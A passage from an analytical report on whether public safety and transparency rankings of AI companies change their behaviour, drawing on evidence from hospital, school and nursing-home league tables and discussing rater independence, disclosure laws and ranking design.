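| Share of these still worse than expected two years later | 1 in 8 | Two thirds | Almost two thirds |

Regression to the mean should have helped the worst hospitals in all three groups, so it does not explain why those in the public report improved so much more. Managers at these hospitals expected the report to affect their public image but not their market share, and they were right about both. Before publication, 40% of the people surveyed could correctly name a poorly rated hospital. Soon afterwards, 63% of those who knew of the report could, but this fell to 46% after two years.

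The study has two weaknesses. First, the hospitals in the public report were all in one region and were not randomly assigned, so only the comparison between private reports and no reports is randomised. Second, the advantage of public over private reports disappeared when Hibbard and colleagues adjusted for hospitals' size and the precision of their scores. Both groups then improved by about the same amount, and both did better than the hospitals with no report. The public group came out ahead again only when the researchers left out one large regional hospital, whose rating had fallen. It is fairly safe to conclude that telling hospitals their results led to improvement. Publishing the results probably led to further improvement, but this is less certain.

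### The dispute over New York's bypass deaths

New York's adjusted death rate after bypass surgery fell sharply between 1989 and 1992. Chassin argued that publishing death rates had prompted hospitals with high rates to act. Bevan and colleagues attributed the hospitals' response to reputational damage, because those hospitals had not lost patients.

How much patients gained is disputed. Hospitals were also recording more illness in their patients, which made the fall look larger than it was. Dranove and colleagues found that sicker heart attack patients did worse after the reports began.

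Both accounts can be true. A hospital with a bad record may have improved its surgery while surgeons elsewhere turned away risky patients. New York's experience is therefore good evidence that publication changes what doctors and hospitals do, but much weaker evidence that it saves lives.

### England and Wales after devolution

Wales gained control of its own schools and hospitals in 1999. Until then it had run them in much the same way as England, so researchers could compare the two countries when their policies diverged. School league tables had appeared in both since 1992. When Wales abolished its tables and England kept them, Burgess and colleagues estimated the effect by a method called difference-in-differences:

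- effect of abolition = change in Welsh results − change in English results over the same period

The researchers compared pupils who took their GCSEs before Wales announced the decision with pupils who chose their GCSE courses afterwards. They then subtracted the change in England from the change in Wales, which removes anything that affected both countries equally, such as easier exams. Relative to England, Welsh results fell by 1.92 grades per pupil, or about one grade in each of two subjects. The share of pupils with at least five good passes fell by 3.4 percentage points.

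The decline was confined to schools below the top quarter of the tables. Results fell by a similar amount on a measure that the tables had never included, so Welsh schools had probably not merely stopped gaming the tables. The effect was also much the same whether or not schools competed for pupils. If the tables had worked mainly through parents' choices, removing them should have mattered more where parents had more schools to choose from.

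Burgess and colleagues looked for other explanations, such as changes in school inspections, and found none. But this was one decision in one country, and anything else that held back Welsh schools after 2001 would produce the same pattern in the data. Education authorities also read the tables and could put pressure on weak schools, so the effect may not be due to reputation alone. The Welsh government changed its mind in 2011, and publicity about the study contributed to that, according to the University of Bristol's *Raising school attainment and informing parent choice*.

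*Does 'naming and shaming' work for schools and hospitals?* (Bevan and Wilson, 2013) pairs these results with a similar comparison of hospital waiting times in England and Wales. From 2001 to 2005, England rated each hospital trust from zero to three stars, mainly on whether it met waiting-time targets. Wales had no such ranking, and its hospital managers believed that missing a target would bring them extra money.

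Besley, Bevan and Burchardi (2009), in *Naming and shaming*, estimated the effect for an English trust with a waiting list of median length. The 12-month target eliminated waits of more than a year, and the nine-month target cut the number of patients waiting nine to 12 months by 67%. Some of the improvement came from gaming, as hospitals rearranged their lists to meet particular targets.

University of Bristol's *The success of ‘naming and shaming’*, a summary by Bevan and Wilson, attributes the improvement mainly to reputation. But English managers also had reason to fear for their jobs, since six of the 12 trusts that received no stars in 2001 lost their chief executives. The comparison with Wales shows that the English system as a whole reduced long waits, but it cannot separate the effect of the stars from that of the sackings.

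### Why reviews find weaker effects

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, found much less. Its 2018 review, Metcalfe and colleagues' *Impact of public release of performance data on the behaviour of healthcare consumers and providers*, covers 12 studies with data on more than 7,570 hospitals, doctors and other providers. Publishing performance data seemed to make little or no difference to which services patients used or how providers performed. Some patients' health may have improved slightly. The reviewers had low certainty in all of these findings.

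This is partly because the review and the natural experiments mostly measured different things. Several of the review's 12 studies examined patients' choices, on which other research also finds almost no effect. Only one study, with 82 providers, contributed to the finding on providers' overall performance. The natural experiments in Wales and England measured what schools and hospitals achieved, which can improve even if patients and parents ignore the figures.

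The studies in the review also covered different forms of publication, from mailings to posters. According to Besley and colleagues, Hibbard argues that a report can damage a reputation only if it ranks organisations, reaches a wide audience, is easy to understand and will appear again. School league tables and star ratings met all four conditions. Besley and colleagues also note that publication alone often has little effect in other public services, and the star ratings were backed by the threat of dismissal.

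Averages can also hide large improvements among the worst performers. Suppose publication raises the scores of the worst 25 of 100 hospitals by eight points and has no effect on the other 75. The average gain is two points, which a small study could easily miss.

The review does not rule out an effect of publication, but the natural experiments do not show that every ranking will work. *Measuring success* (Foley and Goldstein, 2012), which also found little good evidence on league tables, suggests that institutions could avoid some of the side effects by using the tables internally instead of publishing them. The gains from private reports in Wisconsin give this idea some support.

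Most of this evidence comes from public services or nonprofit hospitals. A closer precedent for AI companies is the American register of toxic chemicals, which publishes how much each factory releases. Besley and colleagues cite Pawson, who judged the register ineffective, but also Fung and O'Rourke, who found that releases fell by 45% in the register's first eight years and attributed the fall to public pressure on the worst polluters.

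### Who might act on the AI rankings

The AI Safety Index meets Hibbard's four conditions reasonably well. It ranks companies, gives them letter grades that anyone can understand, receives press coverage and appears about twice a year. But the Future of Life Institute cannot dismiss a chief executive or withhold money, so the results for ordinary public reports are a better guide to the index's likely effect than those for star ratings. Any pressure on AI companies has to come from customers, staff, investors or legislators, whose opinions matter to them.

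Customers could switch more easily than patients in Wisconsin, since changing to another chatbot may take only a few minutes, but they have less reason to. A patient who picks a safer hospital reduces her own risk of dying, whereas someone who stops using a model because it could help terrorists make a pathogen is hardly any safer, because the terrorists can still use it. Customer choice should work better for harms to users themselves, such as breaches of privacy or bad advice to a distressed teenager, but an overall grade mixes these with everything else it covers.

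Business customers may demand openness, since companies that sell mainly to businesses did best in Stanford's 2025 transparency index. But two of these companies, AI21 Labs and Amazon, scored only 25 and 12 in 2023, so their customers had evidently not made them open before the index began. Wan and colleagues report that one company declined to take part in 2025, saying this kind of transparency was not appropriate for a company serving businesses.

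Staff may have more influence. Hibbard and colleagues point out that a hospital with a damaged reputation may struggle to recruit doctors and nurses. AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, some of whom care a lot about safety. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). That is plausible, but Tegmark has an interest in the index's success, and the article gives no example of a decision that changed.

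Investors would have a financial reason to pay attention to the rankings if low grades predicted lawsuits, fines or lost contracts. It is too early to tell whether they do, because the data cover only nine companies and four editions.

The most specific claim of influence concerns legislators. According to Wan and colleagues, the 2023 transparency index contributed to the European Union's disclosure requirements for general-purpose AI models and to a bill in the United States Congress, the Foundation Model Transparency Act. This is the Stanford team's own account of its influence. If it is correct, the list of things that companies should disclose probably mattered more than the companies' ranking, since a disclosure law applies to companies whatever their rank. Influence through legislation would be different from influence through choice or reputation, and it could work even if companies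 ignored their scores.

### What happened to transparency

Stanford's index provides the longest record of how AI companies have behaved while being ranked.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Companies that agreed to submit reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | Stanford did not ask for reports |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 14 of 19 (74%) |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 7 of 23 (30%) |

The rise in 2024 is the best evidence that an AI ranking has led companies to act. On average, the companies published new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and every company that had been in the first edition published some. Wan and colleagues add that companies set up internal processes to prepare their reports.

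The companies with the lowest scores gained the most, as in the hospital and school studies. AI21 Labs gained 50 points and Amazon 29, while Meta gained six and OpenAI one. But low-scoring companies also had more left to disclose, and the Stanford team had started asking companies for information directly, which may have mattered as much as the earlier grade.

Much of the progress did not last, although the fall in the average exaggerates the decline. The four companies that Stanford scored for the first time in 2025 averaged 21.5 points. Without them the average would have been about 49, so they account for about half of the 17-point fall. The indicators also changed. But companies did withdraw some information, including AI21 Labs, the greatest success of 2024.

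The fall in participation is harder to dismiss. Stanford contacted four more companies in 2025 than in 2024, but if 14 had agreed again, the share would still have been 61%. Only seven agreed, and all of them had submitted reports the year before, so the index gained no new participants. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that Anthropic and Mistral, which had written their own reports in 2024, left Stanford to write them in 2025. Mistral's score fell by 37 points. Among the companies that declined altogether, one did not consider itself an AI developer and another said its team was too busy. None of this suggests that companies were very afraid of a bad score.

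The Future of Life Institute has had more success with its survey. Five of the eight companies answered it for the December 2025 edition, which *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) presents as a breakthrough, and five of nine answered in 2026. Tegmark told Axios that this "shows that they care". But answering 35 questions is much less work than documenting 100 indicators, and it does not commit a company to changing anything.

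### Policies adopted after a poor grade

If a bad grade prompts companies to act, the most obvious response would be to publish a missing policy. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud all received a D or D- overall in December 2025. When the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, none of them had a published safety framework.

The institute found that five other companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, had published or updated fuller frameworks. But it links these updates to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. A company facing such a deadline would probably have updated its framework even if the institute had not given it a C.

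A company can also respond by disputing its grade. Mistral, which came last in July 2026, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights and let customers add their own safeguards. Such an objection may be correct, but a company that makes it may still act on the result. In Wisconsin, the hospitals in the public report were the most critical of its validity, especially those with the worst maternity scores. Yet the low-scoring hospitals in the public report took more steps to improve maternity care than similar hospitals in the other two groups.

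### The weakened pledges to pause

The biggest change in companies' commitments went against the index's recommendations. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause development near certain danger thresholds, and some had made a pause depend on what competitors did. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

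The scores hardly reflected the change. Anthropic's stayed near 2.66, and Meta's rose. One reason is that the pledges are a small part of the index. If the reviewers had lowered Anthropic's Safety Frameworks grade by a full letter, its overall score would have fallen by a sixth of a point (0.17), and it would still have come first by a wide margin.

A ranking also does little to penalise something that all the leaders do together. If four companies lose the same number of points, their order stays the same, and these four were so far ahead of most of the others that they were unlikely to be overtaken. Their grades could still have fallen, but a company that mainly compares itself with its rivals would have seen no reason to keep its pledge.

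The written findings may have put more pressure on the companies than the grades did. Axios led its article with the retreat from the pledges and mentioned the ranking only afterwards, so the index did publicise the subject. But a company that pauses could lose its lead over competitors, which would be worse for it than bad publicity. According to the institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, provided companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. A ranking cannot assure a company that the others will stop too.

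This record shows that the index did not prevent the retreat. The scores are not enough to tell whether the companies would have retreated further without it.

### Avoiding the bottom without competing for the top

Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies avoid the bottom of the ranking without competing for the top. They base this on the five members of the Frontier Model Forum, which all finished in the middle seven of 13 places in 2025. The chance of this happening at random is 1.6%, but that figure makes the pattern look stronger than it is, because the researchers noticed the pattern after seeing the results.

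The earlier editions provide some further support. The scores of the same five companies ranged from 12 to 54 in 2023, from 41 to 60 in 2024, and from 31 to 46 in 2025. Amazon, which was last in 2023, rose to 41 points and then stopped improving. Meta and OpenAI, two of the early leaders, let their scores fall. We would expect this pattern if companies wanted only an unremarkable score.

Research on public services suggests the same. The top quarter of Welsh schools did no worse without league tables. Bevan and colleagues also cite Michael Barber, who oversaw public service targets for the British government. Barber thought pressure from above could quickly take a service from "awful" to "adequate", but agreed it could not make one excellent.

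The pattern could also arise because extreme scores tend to move towards the average, or because the five companies have similar secrets to protect from one another. xAI also does not fit the theory. It tied for last place in Stanford's index in December 2025, and a few months later it stopped answering the Future of Life Institute's survey. Scores in the safety index do not bunch in the middle either, since Anthropic's is twice Meta's. The suggestion is therefore reasonable for transparency among the largest established companies, but it rests on five companies in one index. It would be more convincing if a large company that fell close to last place recovered to the middle in the next edition and then stopped improving.

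### A study that could show cause

Comparing scores from before and after a ranking's publication cannot show what the ranking caused. Between December 2025 and July 2026, companies released new models, faced new lawsuits and prepared for new laws, and the institute changed its panel and some of its indicators. Any of these could have raised or lowered a score. To isolate the ranking's effect, researchers need to know what the same companies would have done without it.

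Copying the Wisconsin experiment with 12 companies would not work well, because each of the three groups would have only four companies, and a single unusual one could reverse the result, as the large regional hospital nearly did. Researchers could randomise safety practices instead of companies. For each company, a rater would list 60 practices that the company had not adopted and divide them at random into three groups of 20. The rater would include one group in a public ranking, report another to the company in private, and tell nobody about the third. A year later, assessors who did not know which practices were in which group would check whether the company had adopted each one.

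Suppose the results were as follows.

| Group of practices | Total across 12 companies | Adopted within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Public ranking | 240 | 48 (20%) |
| Private report | 240 | 30 (12.5%) |
| Held back | 240 | 24 (10%) |

New laws, lawsuits and competition would affect all three groups alike, because every company has practices in each group. The difference of 7.5 percentage points between the public and private groups would therefore estimate what publicity adds. Its standard error would be about 3.3 points if the practices were independent of one another, so chance would be unlikely to explain it. The difference of 2.5 points between the private group and the practices held back would be too small to distinguish from chance.

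The practices would not be independent, since a company that rewrites its safety framework may adopt ten of them at once. The researchers would have to allow for this and might need several rounds to get a clear answer. A public ranking might also lead a company to improve in areas that the ranking left out, which would make the ranking's effect look smaller than it was. The rater would have to keep a third of its criteria secret for a year, but it could deposit the full list with an outsider at the start to prove that it had not chosen the secret criteria afterwards. As far as possible, the list should consist of practices that outsiders can check, such as giving independent testers access before a release, so that a company could not meet a criterion just by rewording a document.

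Even a clear result would not show why companies had responded. To find out, researchers could ask managers, as Hibbard and colleagues did, whether they expected the ranking to affect their public image or sales. They could also ask about recruitment, investment and new laws, and compare the answers with records of refused job offers, lost contracts and questions from legislators.

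## Who does the rating and what they can check

A study like this would need assessors who are independent, with no stake in the result, and who have enough access to see whether a company has really adopted each practice. A university researcher with no ties to OpenAI may be independent but know nothing about how it guards its model weights. OpenAI's security staff know this, but they have a stake in the result because OpenAI pays them.

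A rater who gains access to an AI company usually gives up some independence, because companies decide whom to let in and often pay the people they choose. Holmes reports in *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have hired the same start-up, Irregular, to test how people might misuse their models. Working for a company can also limit what a tester may publish. FAR.AI says in its policies, *We are committed to transparency*, that it may sign confidentiality agreements with clients and so often cannot comment on its tests of unreleased models.

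A rater can have both qualities if the law gives it a right of entry. Inspectors have that right in American nursing homes, but the homes' public ratings also use figures that the homes report themselves. This has let researchers compare the two kinds of evidence.

### Inspected and self-reported stars

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, has rated nursing homes from one to five stars since 2008. Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2016), in *Five-star ratings for sub-par service*, describe how it combined the evidence in the early years. Inspectors visited each home and gave it a baseline of one to five stars. The home then reported its own staffing and quality of care:

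- overall stars = inspection stars + 1 for each self-reported domain with five stars − 1 for each self-reported domain with one star

A home with three stars from inspectors could therefore reach five by reporting excellent staffing and care. In a sample of 1,219 Californian homes, 125 did this, while only four fell from five stars to three. The average profit per resident per day was $10.44 at three-star homes and $16.88 at five-star homes. Han and colleagues also cite research by Werner, which found that one-star homes lost 8% of their market share after the ratings appeared and five-star homes gained more than 6%.

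Between 2009 and 2013, the share of nursing homes with four or five stars overall rose from 35% to 55%. CMS awards inspection stars on a curve within each state, so the fact that their distribution did not change proves little. The low correlation between inspection stars and self-reported stars, only about 0.2, is a stronger reason for doubt. Self-reported stars also did not predict better results at the next year's inspection.

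A low correlation could mean that inspectors and self-reports measure different things, so Han and colleagues also looked at complaints. These differed significantly among homes with the same overall rating, but not among homes with the same inspection rating, even though self-reported figures had given some of those homes more stars overall. The extra stars were apparently of no use to families. Even so, the researchers identified only about 6% of the homes under suspicion as likely to have inflated their figures.

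### Checking self-reports against hospital bills

Hospital bills provide a more direct test of nursing homes' reports, because a home cannot alter the bill a hospital sends to Medicare when a resident breaks a hip. *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* (Sanghavi and Chen, 2023) used bills from 2011 to 2017 to check reports from 13,179 homes. The homes had reported 60.0% of 98,669 falls that put a resident in hospital with a major injury, and 67.7% of 39,894 severe pressure ulcers.

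| | Homes that reported under half of these falls | Homes that reported at least 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of falls reported | 33.0% | 94.3% |
| Hospital stays for these falls per 100 residents | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Stars for quality of care, largely self-reported | 3.69 | 3.52 |
| Stars from inspectors | 2.69 | 2.84 |

The nursing homes that left out most of their falls received slightly more stars for quality and slightly fewer from inspectors. Some of them may have been careless rather than dishonest. In states where homes reported more of their falls, they tended to report fewer of their pressure ulcers, which we would not expect if each home were either consistently honest or consistently dishonest.

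The inspector general of the US health department later found much the same. According to slides from the advocacy group LTCCC (2026), the office identified 42,864 such falls in hospital bills from July 2022 to June 2023. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) found that homes did not report 43% of them, or about 18,400. The homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to have reported these falls, so a family that chose a home for its low rate may have chosen one that failed to report falls.

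CMS has gradually replaced self-reports with records that are harder for nursing homes to manipulate. *Transition to Payroll-Based Journal (PBJ) Staffing Measures on the Nursing Home Compare* (2018) announced that staffing ratings would use payroll data. If a home sends no data, or an audit finds serious errors in its data, it gets one star for staffing and loses a star overall for three months. A Kaiser Health News analysis, reported by the trade publication McKnight's, found that payroll data showed lower staffing than the old self-reports at seven in ten homes, with an average decrease of 12%.

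In January 2026, CMS began using insurance records to supplement nursing homes' own reports of how many long-term residents receive antipsychotic drugs, which homes can misuse to sedate people. CMS's *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025) estimated that this would raise the national figure from 14.64% to 16.98%. Outside records can also be wrong. WHCA's *CMS Updates Long Stay Antipsychotic Measure Calculation* reports that CMS had to correct the new figure because it included some residents with schizophrenia whom CMS had meant to exclude. CMS also accepted the HHS inspector general's recommendation to make the data on falls complete and accurate, but the inspector general's office still lists the recommendation as not carried out.

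Inspections have their own weaknesses. *Assessment of Consumer Complaint Investigation Scores, Recertification Survey Scores* notes that inspectors visit nursing homes every nine to 15 months, which critics consider predictable enough for homes to fix problems beforehand. It also quotes a National Academies report that inspectors often miss serious failures of care. The federal inspection budget has not grown since 2015, although complaint investigations have risen by more than 20%. By 2025, some of the inspections used in the ratings were more than 45 months old, and CMS stopped counting the oldest of the three inspections it had used for each home.

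The AI Safety Index and Stanford's transparency index also combine what raters find with what companies report about themselves. AI companies have the same reason as nursing homes to leave out bad news, and raters have no independent record, such as an inspection or a hospital bill, to check the companies' answers against. The size of the errors in nursing homes can't be used to estimate the size of the errors for AI companies, because falls and safety policies are too different.

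### What each method can verify

A rater can study an AI company from outside, question it, test its models or examine its internal records.

| Method | What it can verify | What it misses | Does the company have to agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk review | What the company has published, and whether it has openly broken a promise | Unpublished practices, and whether staff follow the documents | No |
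| Company survey | What the company is willing to state | Whether the statement is true | Yes |
| Tests of released models | How the public model behaves in those tests | Security, governance and models in internal use | No |
| Tests before release | How a model behaves while the company can still change it | Whether the company acts on the findings | Yes |
| Audit | Whether internal records and systems match what the company says | Anything outside the agreed scope | Yes, unless the law requires it |

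Suppose a company says that only ten employees can copy its model weights. A desk reviewer can confirm that the company has said so, and the company may explain in a survey how it restricts other employees' access. Testing the model's answers can't show whether the claim is true. An auditor could look at the list of accounts with permission to copy the weights and the log of who has used those accounts. None of the six raters audits companies for its ranking.

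Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that, without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell whether a company does more than it publishes or less than it promises. Few companies have done much to arrange such checks. Seven of the twelve frameworks that SaferAI scored got 0% for involving even an internal auditor. In a press release, G42 went further than most by promising annual external reviews as well as internal audits.

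An audit's value depends on the auditor's independence, which raters have to judge from outside. For its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute rightly asked companies to describe their financial and governance ties with each outside evaluator and to say whether the evaluator depends on them commercially, but the answers are self-reported.

### What disclosure laws add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they manage risks from using their models internally. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. Failing to publish one of these documents, which previously only left a gap in a developer's scorecard, may now break the law.

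The law also forbids materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk or follows its framework. This ban should make published documents more trustworthy, and it could cover what a company tells a rater in a survey. An honest mistake is not an offence if the company had reasonable grounds for what it said.

Some of the most useful evidence goes only to governments. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office will publish only anonymised summaries. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, according to Stelling and colleagues. A company could give the AI Office an excellent framework but fail a rater's desk review because it published nothing.

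The Future of Life Institute does not use these laws or newer ones from New York and Illinois as grading thresholds, so a company can comply with the law and still get a low grade.

A legal duty to disclose does not guarantee that companies disclose everything. Nursing homes, for example, were required to report serious falls, and investigators discovered the unreported ones only because hospitals had kept separate records. No outsider keeps such records for most of what AI companies do internally.

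### The Future of Life Institute's own campaigns

Each organisation that rates AI developers has its own interests. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against what it sees as a reckless race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. When it released its July 2026 index, Tegmark said AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", Axios reports. The institute also organised the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support.

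Two of the ten Information Sharing indicators are whether a company has endorsed that statement and whether it answered the institute's survey. Companies therefore earn credit for supporting the institute's campaign and for cooperating with its research. Answering the survey gives readers more information, but endorsing the statement shows only what a company thinks should happen. A company could decline to sign and still have excellent safeguards.

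The effect on a company's overall score depends on how much weight reviewers give the two indicators within the domain, which counts for a sixth of the total. If they make up a share s of the domain, an A (4.0) on both instead of an F (0) adds 4 × s ÷ 6 points to the overall score.

| Combined share of the domain | Points added to the overall score |
|---|---|
| 20% (all ten indicators equal) | 0.13 |
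| 50% | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.67 |

With equal weights, the two indicators could close only one of the eight gaps between neighbouring companies in July 2026, the 0.01 points between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. With half of the domain's weight, they could close five. Reviewers probably didn't give them that much weight, but outsiders cannot check because the individual grades are confidential.

The institute's concerns affect the index more through its choice of domains than through the two indicators. Existential Safety makes up a sixth of the total, and the institute acknowledges that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly cover companies' strategies for existential risk. A reader who thinks these risks are exaggerated has more reason to object to that domain. Removing it would raise most companies' scores but would not change their order by average letter grade.

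A campaigning organisation may benefit from low grades across the whole industry, since they support its case for regulation. It has less obvious reason to favour Anthropic over Google DeepMind, although one indicator gives credit to companies whose leaders speak publicly about catastrophic risks, as the institute wants them to.

Outside reviewers award the grades, which is the main safeguard. The institute says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and it publishes the evidence they receive. Some reviewers are also campaigners. Sneha Revanur, for example, founded Encode, which advocates AI regulation, and the index assesses companies' positions on regulation. Her advocacy is not a financial conflict, and experts on AI regulation who have no opinion about it would be hard to find.

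### SaferAI and the framework it helped to write

Stelling and colleagues disclose in two footnotes that SaferAI contributed to G42's safety framework, which they rank third with a score of 24%. G42 says it developed the framework with SaferAI and METR, another nonprofit that evaluates AI risks. In its press release, G42 adds that their advice helped shape its approach to governance and reducing risks.

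Governance was also G42's best dimension, at 38% compared with 17% to 24% in the other three. That put it second to Anthropic and ahead of OpenAI, which scored 35%. If G42 had scored the median of 20% on governance, its overall score would have been just under 20%, and it would have ranked fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind.

G42's high place is weak evidence that SaferAI's criteria identify good frameworks, because SaferAI helped to produce both the criteria and G42's framework. This does not show that SaferAI favoured G42, since even an honest adviser will recommend what it believes a good framework should contain and later give credit for it. G42's framework may be better because of that advice.

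SaferAI publishes its reasoning, so anyone who suspects favouritism can check G42's 65 scores against those of other companies. This is a better safeguard than the disclosure alone, which only gives readers a reason to be suspicious.

Less is public about who funds SaferAI. On its page on Manifund, a website for charitable grants, SaferAI says that it cannot publicly name all its funders but that they come from the wider AI safety field. One is Adam Gleave, who gave it most of what remained of a personal grantmaking budget, about $125,000, and declared no significant relationship with its staff. Gleave is the co-founder and chief executive of FAR.AI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence. Because the raters share ideas, data and some funding, agreement between them is weaker confirmation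 than agreement between independent raters would be.

### A move from Stanford to Google

Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers on Stanford's 2025 transparency index, joined Google in October 2025, two months before the index appeared. Wan and colleagues disclose this on the first page. They state that the team had already finalised every score, that Klyman had no further involvement, and that a colleague, Rishi Bommasani, independently reviewed his contributions.

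The review matters more than the dates, because people usually discuss a job before they start it. Google's score of 41 was about average, which doesn't suggest special treatment. Readers can also look up the disclosure behind each point Google received.

### Raters that sell to the companies they rank

Gray Swan has the closest commercial ties to the developers it ranks. RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure* reports that 11 recent system cards name it as a security evaluator, including cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In Madrona's *Defining The Frontier of AI Security*, one of Gray Swan's investors says that these three companies use its products, as do Amazon and Google DeepMind. Gray Swan's *Latest News* reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also sponsored one of its public competitions to attack AI agents. PulseAugur notes that Zico Kolter,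 one of Gray Swan's founders, sits on OpenAI's board.

A founder of Gray Swan is a director of OpenAI, whose GPT-6.2 Astra came first in Gray Swan's test for cheating. Google DeepMind is also on the investor's list, but its Gemini 3.8 Flash did worst, so the results do not simply follow Gray Swan's commercial interests.

Gray Swan's customers could have an advantage even if it scores every model honestly. The company trains its security products on more than a million attacks collected from its competitions. A developer that fixes the weaknesses these products find may do better on benchmarks written by the same company. The fixes would be real, but the benchmarks might exaggerate how well the model resists other people's attacks. Keeping the test questions private does not remove this advantage or the conflict of interest.

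FAR.AI also works for developers, but it is a nonprofit and publishes rules to limit their influence. Companies that develop AI for profit may provide no more than 10% of its yearly revenue, an amount it could survive losing. Its leaders must approve each contract, and it has turned down work that would have restricted its right to publish. It promises to disclose what share of its revenue comes from these companies, and never to sign an agreement that would stop it from commenting freely on a publicly available model. Most of its money comes from elsewhere, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes commitments from several funders meant to protect its independence.

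FAR.AI had worked with some of the companies before it ranked them. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that FAR.AI tested GPT-5 and that both OpenAI and Google fixed problems after it shared its findings. In the later ranking, OpenAI's newer model withstood attack but Google's did not, so cooperating was not enough to earn a good score. Since FAR.AI ranks models that are already public, another tester could attack the same ones and compare results without asking the developers for access.

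## Design choices that make a ranking informative

A rater who cannot inspect a company still decides how to score the evidence, combine the scores and present them, and these decisions affect how much readers can learn. A ranking is informative if its results depend on how safe the companies are and readers can use it to decide, for example, which model a hospital should not buy or which practice a company should fix. A ranking that meets neither condition is performative, meaning that it looks like an assessment but readers learn nothing about safety from it.

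A ranking is more informative when it uses indicators that careful companies are much more likely to meet than careless ones. Suppose half of all companies are careful and half are careless. If 90% of the careful companies and 80% of the careless ones publish a whistleblowing policy, a company with a policy has a 53% chance of being careful (90 ÷ 170), barely above the initial 50%. If 80% of the careful companies and 20% of the careless ones pass an outside test of their safeguards, a company that passes has an 80% chance of being careful.

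After a decade of league tables in public services, a Royal Statistical Society working party examined many of these decisions in *Performance indicators* (Bird, Cox and colleagues, 2005). The working party regards performance indicators as screening devices, which show where to look more closely, and warns against reading more into them. It also wants raters to write a protocol before they start, setting out what they want to find out, how they will define, check and analyse each indicator, and what harmful side effects they expect. In *Hospital league tables*, published in Significance, the working party's chair recalls arguing that the protocol should be public. A public protocol would make it harder for a rater of AI developers to choose weights or grade boundaries after seeing which companies those choices favour.

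### Bands, ranks and funnel plots

Bird and colleagues advise against league tables that do not show how uncertain the ranks are. Putting institutions into a few broad bands avoids claiming a difference between every pair of neighbours, but it makes the boundaries matter more. When the British government gave hospitals star ratings, a third star could be worth more than a million pounds, according to Plus' *Monitoring monitors*. A hospital close to the boundary could gain or lose that money by chance. Bird and colleagues therefore ask raters to allow for uncertainty when they define the bands, and to show how certain each institution's band is.

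It also recommends considering the funnel plot, a chart that David Spiegelhalter used to compare hospitals without ranking them. Each dot is a hospital. The horizontal axis shows its number of patients, and the vertical axis shows its result, such as the share of patients who return as emergencies. A straight line marks the average, and curves above and below it mark the range in which an average hospital's result would usually fall. The curves are far apart on the left, where hospitals have few patients and luck affects results most, and get closer together towards the right, which gives the chart its funnel shape.

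Suppose the average readmission rate is 8%, and the curves contain about 95% of the results that an average hospital could get by chance.

| Patients | Range for an average hospital | Position of a hospital with a rate of 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5–15.5% | Inside the funnel |
| 200 | 4.2–11.8% | Just above it |
| 800 | 6.1–9.9% | Far above it |

A reader ignores the differences between hospitals inside the funnel and asks questions about those outside it. Spiegelhalter's plot of stroke patients in England and Wales made the unusual hospitals stand out without implying an order among the rest. But about five out of 100 average hospitals would fall outside this funnel by chance, so being outside it does not prove that a hospital's care is bad.

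Funnel plots would suit tests of AI models if some models had faced many more scenarios than others. They would add little to the Future of Life Institute's grades, which have no equivalent of a patient count. The average is a poor standard for an industry in which every company may be doing too little. A rater could instead draw the central line at the highest acceptable rate of failure. The funnel would then sort models into those that clearly meet the standard, those that clearly miss it, and those that need more testing.

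### One overall grade or a profile

Bird and colleagues would resist combining indicators into a single figure, because the weights express values on which people can reasonably differ. They prefer to show a few separate dimensions side by side. If someone really needs a single figure, they would leave combining the indicators to the last stage.

A single grade can hide differences between areas, as inspections of English schools show. Until 2024 the schools inspectorate, Ofsted, gave each state school an overall grade of outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate, and separate grades in four areas. Schools Week's *Some Ofsted reports will seem more positive without headline grades* describes FFT Education Datalab's analysis of 3,660 inspection reports. Nearly all the outstanding schools had the same grade in all four areas, as did 70% of the good schools, but only 20% of those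 requiring improvement and 25% of the inadequate ones did. The overall grade therefore hid the most about the weaker schools, where parents and managers had the most reason to ask what was wrong.

In the lower half of the AI Safety Index, Alibaba Cloud and xAI have similar totals but very different grades for Current Harms. Someone choosing a model for teenagers therefore needs the domain grades more than the totals.

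### Ofsted's report cards

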